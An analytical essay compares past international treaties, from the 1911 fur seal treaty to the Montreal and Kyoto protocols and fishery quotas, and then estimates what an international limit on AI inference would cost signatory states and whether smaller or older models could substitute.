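The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 paid hunters to stop killing seals at sea. Most of the seals bred on the American Pribilof Islands, and the rest on a few Russian and Japanese islands. On land, hunters could choose young males and leave the females to breed. But Canadian and Japanese crews shot seals in open water, where many sank before the crews could recover them. Many of the dead were mothers whose pups then starved ashore. The Pribilof herd fell from around two million in the 1860s to about 200,000.

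The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea. In return, the United States and Russia each gave 15 per cent of the skins taken on their islands to Canada and another 15 per cent to Japan. Japan gave 10 per cent of its smaller harvest to each of the other three. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, because the herd was too small at first to yield many skins.

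Barrett (2003), in *The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty and the theory of international cooperation*, uses the case to explain what a successful treaty must do. Ending the hunt at sea made the herd worth more in total, and sharing the skins left all four states better off than before. A state that resumed hunting at sea would forfeit its share. The members also banned imports of skins taken at sea, so other countries had little reason to send ships.

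The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund pays countries' costs of complying, but the seal treaty gave Canada and Japan a share of the profit. Their income grew with the herd, so they gained from protecting it. By the 1940s the Pribilof herd had recovered to well over a million seals. Japan left the treaty in 1941, complaining that the seals ate too many fish, but the four countries made a similar agreement in 1957.

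The seal treaty was easier to design than a mackerel treaty. It had only four members, one of them controlled most of the breeding grounds, on the Pribilof Islands, and a cheaper way of hunting was available. Mackerel have no comparable place where one state could take the whole harvest and send the others their share.

### Do shared stocks fare worse?

McWhinnie (2009), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries*, found that fish stocks shared by more countries were more likely to be overfished, after allowing for differences such as price and how fast a species grows. She used ratings of around 200 stocks, ranging from underfished to depleted, by the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency. The result fits the theory of free riding, but the ratings are coarse. The study also cannot rule out that the result reflects other differences between fish that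 cross many borders and fish that stay near a single coast.

*Failing the High Seas*, by Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly (2010), assessed 18 international fisheries organisations. The organisations scored an average of 57 per cent for their rules on paper and 49 per cent for their results, based on the state of the fish and how heavily boats were catching them. About two-thirds of the stocks they examined were overfished or depleted. Having an organisation was therefore not enough to protect stocks, but the study does not show that the organisations had no effect, because fleets had depleted some stocks before anyone tried to manage them.

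The record for tuna has since improved. In *Seventy Years of Tunas, Billfishes, and Sharks as Sentinels of Global Ocean Biodiversity* (2022), Juan-Jordá and colleagues estimated the extinction risk of 18 species in each year since 1950. The risk to tunas and billfishes, such as marlin and swordfish, rose for decades and then began to fall as the organisations reduced fishing. In 2025 the FAO judged 87 per cent of the main tuna stocks to be sustainably fished, compared with about 65 per cent of all the stocks it assessed.

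Many of the boats that catch tuna also catch sharks, in the same waters and under the same organisations. Juan-Jordá and colleagues found that the risk to sharks kept rising while the risk to tunas fell. Sharks breed more slowly, so they would recover later in any case. But the organisations had also set far fewer limits on catching sharks, which makes it more likely that the limits on tuna helped the tuna recover, and not just luck or better breeding years.

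## Did cost, substitutes or side payments decide which treaties worked?

The cost forecasts for these agreements are hard to compare because forecasters measured different things. The EPA added up American spending on the ozone treaty until 2075, industry economists estimated Kyoto's cost per year, and Ireland's seafood agency counted lost sales. One rough way to compare them is to take the cost to a main payer as a share of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what its economy produces in a year.

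EPA's cost estimate for the Montreal Protocol, $21 billion, was 0.5 per cent of American GDP in 1985, which was about $4.3 trillion. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate for Kyoto, $325 billion in 1990 dollars, was nearly 4 per cent of American GDP in 2000, which was about $8.4 trillion in the same dollars. Relative to GDP, Kyoto's expected cost to the United States was about eight times Montreal's.

Both estimates are present values, meaning discounted totals over decades, so they can't be compared with a yearly cost. WEFA's forecast for Kyoto looks similar but was a yearly cost, about 3 per cent of GDP, while President Clinton's advisers expected roughly 0.1 per cent.

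The yearly costs in these three cases were small relative to GDP. EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to cost Americans $60 billion, before discounting, over about 90 years. That is some $670 million a year, or less than 0.02 per cent of GDP in 1985. Destroying its chemical weapons cost the United States about $1 billion a year for four decades, or 0.01 per cent of GDP in 1997, when it ratified the ban. The catch limits that scientists advised for 2026 would cost Irish boats €63 million in sales, also about 0.01 per cent of Ireland's GDP.

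| Treaty | Expected cost to a main payer, as a share of one year's GDP | Substitutes at signing | Who paid whom | Penalty for staying out | Participation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 0.5% in total (US) | On sale for spray cans, promised for other uses | Rich countries paid developing ones, from 1991 | Ban on trade in the chemicals | 198 parties | Mostly good, with some smuggling and illegal production |
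| Kyoto | 3–4% in total (US) | Few and expensive | Buyers of permits and credits paid sellers | None | US never joined, Canada left | Full among 36 countries, helped by surplus permits |
| Paris | Each state decides; 1.3–2.7% of world output in 2050 to stay below 2°C | Solar and wind power, becoming cheaper | Rich countries paid developing ones, mostly in loans | None | Nearly all states, but the US has left | Few duties to break; many pledges late |
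| Chemical weapons | 0.2% in total (US, 1995 estimate) | Other weapons | US and others paid part of Russia's cost | Ban on trade in some chemicals | 193 parties | Declared stocks destroyed, some late; Syria cheated |
| Mackerel quotas | 0.01% a year (Ireland) | None for the fleets | Some states traded quota for access to waters | Little until the 2026 measures against Russia | Four of seven share a deal | Fleets mostly kept to quotas that were too high |

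### Cost and who bears it

Expected cost could explain why the Montreal Protocol worked better than the Kyoto Protocol, but it doesn't explain why countries have failed to limit mackerel fishing. Relative to the size of its economy, Ireland's yearly cost from mackerel limits is no higher than the cost Americans accepted to protect the ozone layer, yet governments have allowed overfishing for most of the past fifteen years.

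One difference is how many people share the cost. EPA's $21 billion came to about $90 per American, and destroying the chemical weapons cost about $120 per American, spread over four decades of taxes. Ireland's €63 million loss would fall mainly on its fishing ports. Mackerel and similar fish directly employ a little over 600 people there, so the loss is on the order of €100,000 in sales per job. A government meets much less resistance when it collects $120 from everyone than when it closes a factory in Killybegs.

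Concentrated losses don't always produce opposition, though, since DuPont supported limits on its own CFCs. Richer states don't always carry out a treaty faster, either. Russia's economy produced about $400 billion in 1997, so every $4 billion it spent on destroying chemical weapons equalled 1 per cent of that year's GDP. Russia paid most of its own costs and still finished six years before the United States, which had far more money but also faced much more opposition from people living near the plants.

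A state's cost relative to its own gain explains more about which treaties worked than its cost alone. The ten-state example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every state gains if all cooperate but each does better by not cooperating. Sunstein argues that neither Montreal nor Kyoto put the United States in that position. It would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, and on the most influential estimates it would have lost from Kyoto even if its compliance had guaranteed that every other country complied.

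Western Europe fits this explanation badly. By simple proportion, Nordhaus and Boyer's figures imply that Kyoto would save the region about 0.03 per cent of its income a century later, and only if governments kept the limits in place throughout. The European Union still paid up to 0.1 per cent of its income a year to comply. Either its governments thought climate change was more dangerous than Nordhaus and Boyer did, or they paid in the hope that other countries would follow.

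### Substitutes, payments and penalties

Atlantic bluefin tuna is evidence that a treaty can work without a substitute for what it restricts. Fleets had no other fish worth nearly as much, but governments cut the quota by more than half and the stock recovered. A low cost of complying, on the other hand, doesn't help much if a factory gains nothing from complying and nobody checks. Factories can destroy the waste gas HFC-23 cheaply, yet measurements of the atmosphere imply that they release more of it than governments report.

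The amount of money rich countries offered is also a poor guide to results, and a payment's purpose seems to matter more than its size. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund was small compared with climate finance, but it paid countries to meet a fixed limit. Kyoto's credits rewarded developing countries for staying outside the limits, and the quota Britain received from its neighbours in the 2025 mackerel deal secured an agreement on a catch well above the scientific advice.

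Penalties for staying out have an equally mixed record. The Paris Agreement has none, and almost every state joined because joining cost so little. The chemical weapons ban restricts trade with outsiders, yet four states remain outside. Even the effect of Montreal's trade ban is in dispute. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a conference paper, reports that Wagner found the ban caused early ratifications to prompt later ones, but that Beron and colleagues (2003) doubt it made the treaty more attractive to join. The same paper describes a clearer success. Members of the Atlantic tuna commission restricted imports of fish caught by ships registered in certain non-member countries, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and others reformed their fisheries and joined. Ships registered in those countries had been selling to the members' markets, so the restrictions hurt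 a business that wanted to regain access.

None of the factors in the table decided the results alone. Whether a large state took part in earnest probably depended most on its own costs and gains, as when the United States did so for ozone but refused to at Kyoto. Payments and trade restrictions then brought in states whose costs and gains were close. Neither has yet persuaded a major power to accept a cost it considered far greater than its gain.

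### Do states comply because treaties ask for little?

Compliance is good in most of the agreements in the table, but scholars disagree about why. The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the early 1990s that states generally intend to keep their promises. When a state breaks a treaty, they thought, the usual causes are ambiguous text, too little money or staff to carry the treaty out, or economic changes the state can't control. They recommended technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and open reporting. They distrusted sanctions, which only powerful states can impose and which work mainly against weak ones.

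Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but argued that this may mean only that states sign easy treaties. Governments choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals. She finds that its orchestras make about as few mistakes at concerts as those in a rival district that kept rehearsals, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

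To allow for this, they proposed measuring a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Each member has more to gain by cheating on a deeper treaty, so deterring it takes a heavier punishment. They illustrated this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other suspends the deal for a time. A suspension of two periods is enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Longer suspensions work for larger cuts, but in their example even ending the deal forever can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal.

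Downs and colleagues drew much of their evidence from arms control. SALT II, the 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, would have let each side's nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, as both were planning. Later treaties required much more of both sides, and one cut warheads by about 40 per cent without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discounted these treaties because the Soviet Union that would have built the weapons no longer existed. That is reasonable for the treaties signed around the time of its collapse, but less so for the 1987 treaty eliminating a class of missiles in Europe, which the Soviet government signed four years before the collapse.

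Their example of oil tankers is more persuasive. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged from three to more than thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast, the seawater that steadies an empty ship, to keep it from mixing with oil. The new tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but nearly every owner installed them. An inspector could see whether a ship had the tanks, which supports the Chayeses' belief in openness. But a port could also detain a ship that lacked them, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day, and inspection alone probably would not have worked as well.

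A treaty can have a high compliance rate without doing much to reduce the risk. Nearly every mackerel fleet kept to its national quota in 2021, but the stock was still overfished. Kyoto's perfect compliance record depended on limits that Russia and Ukraine could hardly have exceeded.

Montreal is harder to classify because its depth depends on what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues considered it shallow, because most of the cuts came before countries had ratified it and other researchers thought that polluters were willing to make them anyway. But EPA expected CFC use to grow by about 4 per cent a year. After twelve years of that growth, half the 1986 level would have been less than a third of business as usual, which is a very deep cut. The same limit was shallow if governments would have restricted CFCs without a treaty.

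Governments later tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out, so Downs and colleagues' argument implies that enforcement should have become stricter too. It did to some extent, since the parties adopted a procedure for dealing with violations and applied the trade ban to newly controlled chemicals. But their largest addition was money for poorer countries, and they have never suspended a country, which is much what the Chayeses would have recommended.

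Incapacity also explains Russia's delay in ending CFC production and much of the delay in destroying chemical weapons. It doesn't explain why Syria hid part of its arsenal or why Canada left Kyoto before the final accounting. Downs and colleagues also cite eleven international fisheries commissions with poor compliance. The main offenders were developed countries that could have afforded to monitor their boats but saw little reason to restrain their own crews while other countries' crews ignored the rules. The Chayeses' account probably covers most breaches, but not those in which a state had a lot to gain, and a deeper treaty would produce more of those.

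### Evidence from larger samples

In 1994 the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta predicted governments' positions on environmental treaties from how badly pollution would harm the country and how much it would cost to reduce. They expected countries that had much to lose from pollution and could cut it cheaply to push for a treaty, and countries with little to lose and high costs to resist. Industrial countries' positions on the ozone treaty and on a 1985 agreement to reduce sulphur emissions in Europe broadly matched the prediction. The United States fits the first description on ozone and the second at Kyoto. Britain's early resistance to controls on CFCs fits the prediction less well.

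Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, asked whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. They compared the design of 211 environmental treaties open to all countries with the number of states that had ratified each by 2006, adjusting for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

| What the treaty contains | Difference in ratifications |
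|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (could be chance) |
| Enforcement | +6% (could be chance) |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Aid for any member | +79% |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% |

These effects multiply in the model, so a treaty with both numerical targets and aid for developing countries should attract about five times as many members as a treaty with neither (0.70 × 7.48 ≈ 5.2). Side payments could therefore more than make up for the members lost to numerical targets.

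An effect of 648 per cent is too large to take literally. Negotiators offer aid when they want poor countries to join, and the sample includes agreements such as a European convention on transporting animals, which had little reason to offer aid to Africa and which few African governments would have wanted to join. Bernauer and colleagues also warn that most of the enforcement clauses they counted are probably nominal, which could explain why the clauses did not deter countries from joining. They also counted every ratification equally. Their model predicted 64 ratifications for Kyoto, which had 109, but most of those countries had no limits to meet, and the largest emitter at the time had not ratified.

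Trade restrictions may attract members where ordinary enforcement clauses don't. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* covers 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. Each additional clause restricting trade was associated with about 15 per cent more states joining after the agreement took effect, and about 23 per cent more amendments. Clauses that made trade easier had no clear effect, and neither did provisions on compliance or enforcement. The link with new members weakened when the researchers controlled for the size of the founding members' economies. Losing access to a large market hurts more, which could explain this, but some agreements may have grown simply because large economies belonged to them.

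A treaty can gain members and amendments without reducing pollution. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured what treaties had achieved, according to Democracy Without Borders, which published the lead researcher's account. Only 82 of those studies, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail to be combined statistically, the researcher told Nautilus in *Do international treaties work?*.

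Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect when the researchers combined the results for each subject. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that outside trade and finance, enforcement through measures such as financial sanctions and expulsion was the only design feature linked to better results. Oversight, openness and complaint procedures made no measurable difference, which counts against the Chayeses' view. But the effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date of signing, before the treaty had legal force, which suggests that persuasion during the negotiations also mattered.

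The title of the 2022 study overstates its evidence. A treaty with no measurable effect may have failed, or researchers may have lacked the data to detect what it did, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties have had too little rigorous study. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the researchers converted each result into a score of how clearly it differed from zero, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Some of the apparent benefit of enforcement may also come from the kind of treaty that gets it, because states accept strong enforcement where they already want a treaty to work, as they often do in trade.

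Together, these studies suggest that aid and trade restrictions help treaties gain members, and that enforcement helps them get results. They offer little evidence that treaties must go without enforcement to attract members, but they don't rule this out, because so few of the treaties in the samples had real penalties.

### What a handful of cases can't settle

The table has five agreements and four possible explanations: cost, substitutes, payments and penalties. Even if each were either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and five agreements can cover at most five. The Montreal Protocol had a low cost to its main sponsor, substitutes in development, a fund and a trade ban, so we can't tell from its success which of these it needed.

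The cases aren't independent. The Paris negotiators let each state set its own limit largely because Kyoto's fixed limits had kept the United States out. Three of the five cost estimates are also for costs to the United States. Its treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, a higher threshold than most governments face, so the differences between the cases may reflect American politics as much as the treaties themselves.

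The sample is also skewed toward famous treaties. People study Montreal because it worked and Kyoto because it disappointed them, and they rarely compare either with the many little-known environmental agreements. The sample leaves out agreements that governments never concluded. If states abandon the most expensive proposals before signing anything, studying only existing treaties will understate how much cost matters.

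Even with so few cases, bluefin tuna shows that a limit can succeed without a substitute, and mackerel shows that a small national cost doesn't guarantee restraint. But the cases can't show how far these findings apply beyond the range of costs that states have actually faced. Among the agreements that held, none cost a main payer more than a few per cent of one year's GDP over the agreement's whole life. WEFA's forecast for Kyoto came closest to a cost of several per cent of GDP every year, and the United States stayed out of that treaty.

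## What would a limit on AI inference cost the states that accepted it?

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests or do tasks. Training produces a large file of numbers called weights. During inference, chips combine the weights with a user's request and produce the answer one short piece of text, or token, at a time. As a rule of thumb, each token takes two arithmetic operations (FLOP) for every weight the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights and writes 100 tokens a second therefore needs 20 trillion operations a second, or 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

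Most proposals for an AI treaty concentrate on training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats a cap on training computation as the usual design, and notes that under such a cap developers would keep improving their models with better data and algorithms. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer, or by running many copies on one problem. LawAI, a legal research group, warned a California policy panel that this growing use of inference could make limits based on training obsolete. The same chips can be used for training and inference, so inspectors need to know what the inference chips are doing to rule out secret training.

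### Four kinds of limit

A speed ceiling limits how many operations per second one AI system or data centre may perform. A national ceiling limits the total for a country. A ban on running models above a capability level rules out those models even if they need few chips. Monitoring allows current uses to continue but requires the owners of large groups of chips to show inspectors what they are running.

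The strictest published proposal is a ban on running capable models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would forbid states to allow the development, possession or use of any system that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. The draft uses training computation as a proxy for capability, and separately bans human-level AI however much computation it took to build. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about twenty times the limit, so the treaty would have shut down the leading chatbots of 2023. States would review the limit at least once a year, and Miotti expected them to lower it as algorithms improved.

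Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, proposes two limits on computation in *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Governments would forbid any AI system to run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. They would also limit the total computation behind any output, including training, to 10²⁷ FLOP. A system running at the maximum speed would reach that total in about 116 days, or sooner once its training was counted. Chips would need regular electronic permission to keep working, and could connect only to other approved chips.

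How much this ceiling would cost depends on what counts as one system. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a system's speed as the computation used to produce its next output, divided by the time taken, and count only calculations that could have affected that output. Two customers' separate conversations do not affect each other, so their computation would not be added together. The chatbot in the example above would run at one five-millionth of the ceiling, and only a single job running across an enormous number of chips would reach it. But the appendixes also suggest, as an approximation, using the speed of the whole cluster that runs a model. A data centre drawing a gigawatt of power can hold about a million H100s, which would put it at ten times the limit unless its owner split it into separate clusters.

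Aguirre calls a computing limit a somewhat blunt tool. He thinks it could stop a runaway to superintelligence, but that only a quite low limit would be likely to prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society. A limit high enough to affect no current customer costs little partly because it isn't designed to address that lesser danger.

Miotti also co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the plan sets the speed ceiling at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a tenth of Aguirre's. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti runs, proposes licences instead of a ceiling. A data centre would need a licence if it exceeded 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s.

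The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti's treaty uses the same threshold, but this ban would apply only to new training, so companies could keep selling access to models they already have. Anyone with more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Nvidia sells them in servers of eight, so the rule would cover a university laboratory with three servers.

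| Proposal | Kind of limit | What it forbids | What it licenses or monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ban on running capable models | Owning or using models developed with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Models above 10²¹ FLOP |
| Aguirre | Speed ceiling | Running above 10²⁰ FLOP/s; more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total | Above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or 10²⁵ FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | Speed ceiling | Running above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s or 10²⁵ FLOP |
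| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring, current uses open | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Training above 10²² FLOP; more than 16 H100s in one place |

None of the four sets a national ceiling on inference, though Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production among the institute's policies, and a tight cap would eventually limit how much inference the world could run. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the investor Albert Wenger's blog Continuations, comes closer to a national ceiling by suggesting an agreement between the United States and China on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. This would limit training and inference together.

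No government appears to have publicly proposed an international limit on inference. The United States has tried to limit other countries' computing, through export rules that did not require it to run fewer models itself. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes an American rule of January 2025 that strictly capped the advanced chips most countries could buy, to keep them behind the leading developers and stop chips reaching China. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. In January 2026 it began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Applicants must certify that the sales will not materially delay American orders.

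### What developers earn and firms gain

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August, and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* put it at almost $70 billion in late September. A jump that large in under seven weeks is a reason to doubt at least one of the OpenAI figures, and the later one rests on unnamed sources. Together the two companies' revenue was roughly $105 billion to $135 billion a year, or 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which is about $32 trillion.

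Investment is far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, mostly on data centres and their equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The companies do not say how much of this is for inference.

The effect on other businesses is harder to see. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

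In software, some of the gain from AI disappears before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). They also found that downloads did not rise to match. An estimate based only on coding activity would therefore greatly overstate what software users would lose under a limit on inference.

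### Why revenue is not the loss

Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 a month for an AI service that saves it $3,000 of staff time, and the developer spends $600 on electricity, chips and staff to provide it. If a treaty ends the service, the firm is $2,000 a month worse off and the developer loses $400 a month in profit. The country's total loss is $2,400 a month, or 2.4 times the service's revenue.

Another firm pays the same $1,000 for an AI service that costs $900 to run, but it saves only $1,100 because an older program does nearly as well. Ending the service costs the country $200 ($1,100 minus $900), a fifth of the revenue. Revenue therefore doesn't measure the loss, and the loss can exceed it. Revenue also leaves out the benefit to people who use a free chatbot and to companies that run models for their own purposes.

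Adding the $725 billion of investment to lost revenue would count the same thing twice, because companies build data centres to earn that revenue. If a treaty stopped a data centre before construction, the builders and steel could go to other projects, but the owners of a finished data centre couldn't get their money back. A limit would therefore waste more if it came after the boom than before it.

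A low estimate of what inference is worth to the United States today is about $50 billion a year. This is the smaller revenue figure, $105 billion, minus running costs, assuming that those costs take half of the revenue and that customers value the services at no more than they pay. The estimate is too low if many customers resemble the first law firm, and it leaves out Google and every other developer.

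A high estimate is that AI adds $480 billion a year to American output, or 1.5 per cent of GDP. This assumes that AI raises output by 3 per cent after costs at the firms that use it, and that those firms produce half of American output, since large firms adopt AI more readily. Few large companies report any effect on profits, so 3 per cent is probably generous for 2026.

### A cost that grows with demand

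These are the values of services people already have. A ceiling set at today's level of inference would leave those services in place and cost nothing on the day it began, but states would later lose the value of the growth it prevented.

Suppose a service worth 100 this year would double in value every year, but a treaty freezes it at its present level. The loss is 100 next year, when the service would have been worth 200, then 300 and 700 in the two years after that. Software improvements may let the same computers do more useful work each year, which would recover some of the loss. The last column assumes that they do 50 per cent more each year.

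| Year after the freeze | Value without a limit | Forgone under the freeze | Forgone if efficiency rises 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 175 |
| 3 | 800 | 700 | 463 |

If AI use starts at 100 and doubles each year, with no gain in efficiency, a freeze forgoes 100, 300 and 700 in the first three years, so each year's loss exceeds all the earlier losses combined. EPA expected CFC use to grow by about 4 per cent a year, and a freeze at that rate forgoes roughly 4, 8 and 12. A ban such as Miotti's would also remove the original 100 where no smaller model could replace it, so the loss would approach 200, 400 and 800.

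The length of the treaty therefore matters as much as the level of the ceiling. Finke found that none of the earlier treaties he surveyed set conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. Scher and colleagues expect that the treaty they propose might have to last decades. Doubling could not continue that long, since $50 billion doubled eleven times is $102 trillion, nearly what the world now produces in a year.

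It is also uncertain whether demand is doubling now. Big companies' data-centre spending is growing almost that fast, but adoption rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, which is equivalent to growth of about 35 per cent a year. If adoption is the better guide and efficiency rises by 50 per cent a year, a freeze on computing wouldn't hold back the use of AI and so would cost nothing.

The dollar figures below assume a freeze at today's level with no gain in efficiency, and compare the loss with American GDP in 2026.

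| Value of inference today | Growth without a limit | Forgone in year 1 | Forgone in year 3 | Year 3 as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 35% a year | $18 billion | $73 billion | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | Doubling | $50 billion | $350 billion | 1.1% |
| $480 billion | Doubling | $480 billion | $3,360 billion | 10.5% |

The bottom row requires AI to add about 3.5 percentage points a year to the growth of an economy that usually grows by 2 or 3 percent. The productivity figures for 2026 show little sign of this. The row is still relevant to what a government might expect, because Finke assumes that the states signing such a treaty would believe in a substantial and lasting rise in growth. People who think AI will soon be powerful enough to endanger everyone usually also think it will soon be extremely useful, so the governments most worried about the danger may also expect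 to give up the most.

### Beside the earlier treaties

Even the cheapest freeze, in the top row, would be expensive compared with the treaties that held. EPA expected giving up CFCs to cost the United States less than 0.02 per cent of GDP a year, and complying with Kyoto cost the European Union at most 0.1 per cent. The freeze would cost about twice the European figure in its third year. Its total cost over the first three years would be 0.4 per cent of one year's GDP, nearly as much as EPA's discounted estimate of the ozone treaty's total cost up to 2075.

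If a service worth $50 billion doubled each year, the total would reach about 4 per cent of one year's GDP by the fourth year. Nordhaus and Boyer put the whole cost of Kyoto to the United States, which stayed out of the treaty, at about the same level. The figure in the bottom row passes WEFA's much more pessimistic forecast for Kyoto, 3 per cent a year, in the second year.

Monitoring could be far cheaper. If inspections, cameras and secure chips added 1 per cent to the four companies' data-centre spending, they would cost about $7 billion a year, or 0.02 per cent of GDP. The chemical weapons inspectors cover some 5,000 plants, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres large enough to hold 100 H100s, although many contain no AI chips. The $7 billion excludes the value of the better models that nobody would train. Under the institute's agreement, a bank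 could still adopt a 2026 model in 2030, and there is plenty of room for that kind of growth because fewer than a quarter of American firms use AI. But the bank would be adopting much the same model as its competitors had four years earlier.

A few American companies and their shareholders would bear most of the lost profit from a freeze. Taiwan and South Korea could lose more relative to the size of their economies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and two of the three firms that make the fast memory these chips need are South Korean. A country that makes neither chips nor leading models would lose the use of new services but hardly any profit.

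## Is there a substitute for AI inference that a treaty forbids?

A firm that loses an AI service under a treaty can look for another way to do the same work. A good substitute gives users most of what they had without bringing back the danger that led states to sign the treaty. A substitute can also create a different danger. HFCs replaced CFCs without harming the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, so governments later restricted them too.

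### Smaller models

Companies often run AI as an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and checking the results. Many of these steps are easy. According to *Exstill* (2026), Belcak and colleagues estimated in 2025 that small models could handle 40 to 70 per cent of the calls that three agent systems make to large models. They also estimated that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

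Small models do much worse when they have to handle a whole task. Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, tried two of them on 30 long programming tasks. One with 27 billion weights completed 5, and one with 2 billion completed none. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.1-Sol completed 29 of 50. When it delegated searches and test runs to the 27-billion-weight model, it still completed 29, and the combined cost fell by 62 per cent. A company under a ceiling on computing could therefore use small helpers to complete perhaps two and a half times as many tasks, but a ban on the most capable models would leave it with only the helpers.

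Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, found a similar division in a working home-automation system. The best model run on a local machine matched two commercial ones, within the margin of chance, on four of five kinds of request. On the fifth, writing code, it succeeded in 40 of 50 cases, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in all 50. Some small models were also unsafe. When users asked for a device the building didn't have, one model tried to operate something anyway in 87 per cent of cases.

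A small model avoids the original danger only if it lacks the dangerous ability, and size is a poor guide to what a model can do. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) reports that a family of models with at most 1.7 billion weights matched models with 70 billion weights from two years earlier.

A treaty that defines dangerous models by their training compute could also forbid the substitute. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a model with 27 billion weights on that much text would take nearly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times the limit in Miotti's draft treaty. A model with 2 billion weights would fall below the limit, but the one that Gu and Lin tested could not complete any of the programming tasks alone.

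### Older models

Older large models come closer to providing the full service. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. A user who switched to a model a few months behind would lose little at first, but the loss would grow if the treaty held models at that level for years.

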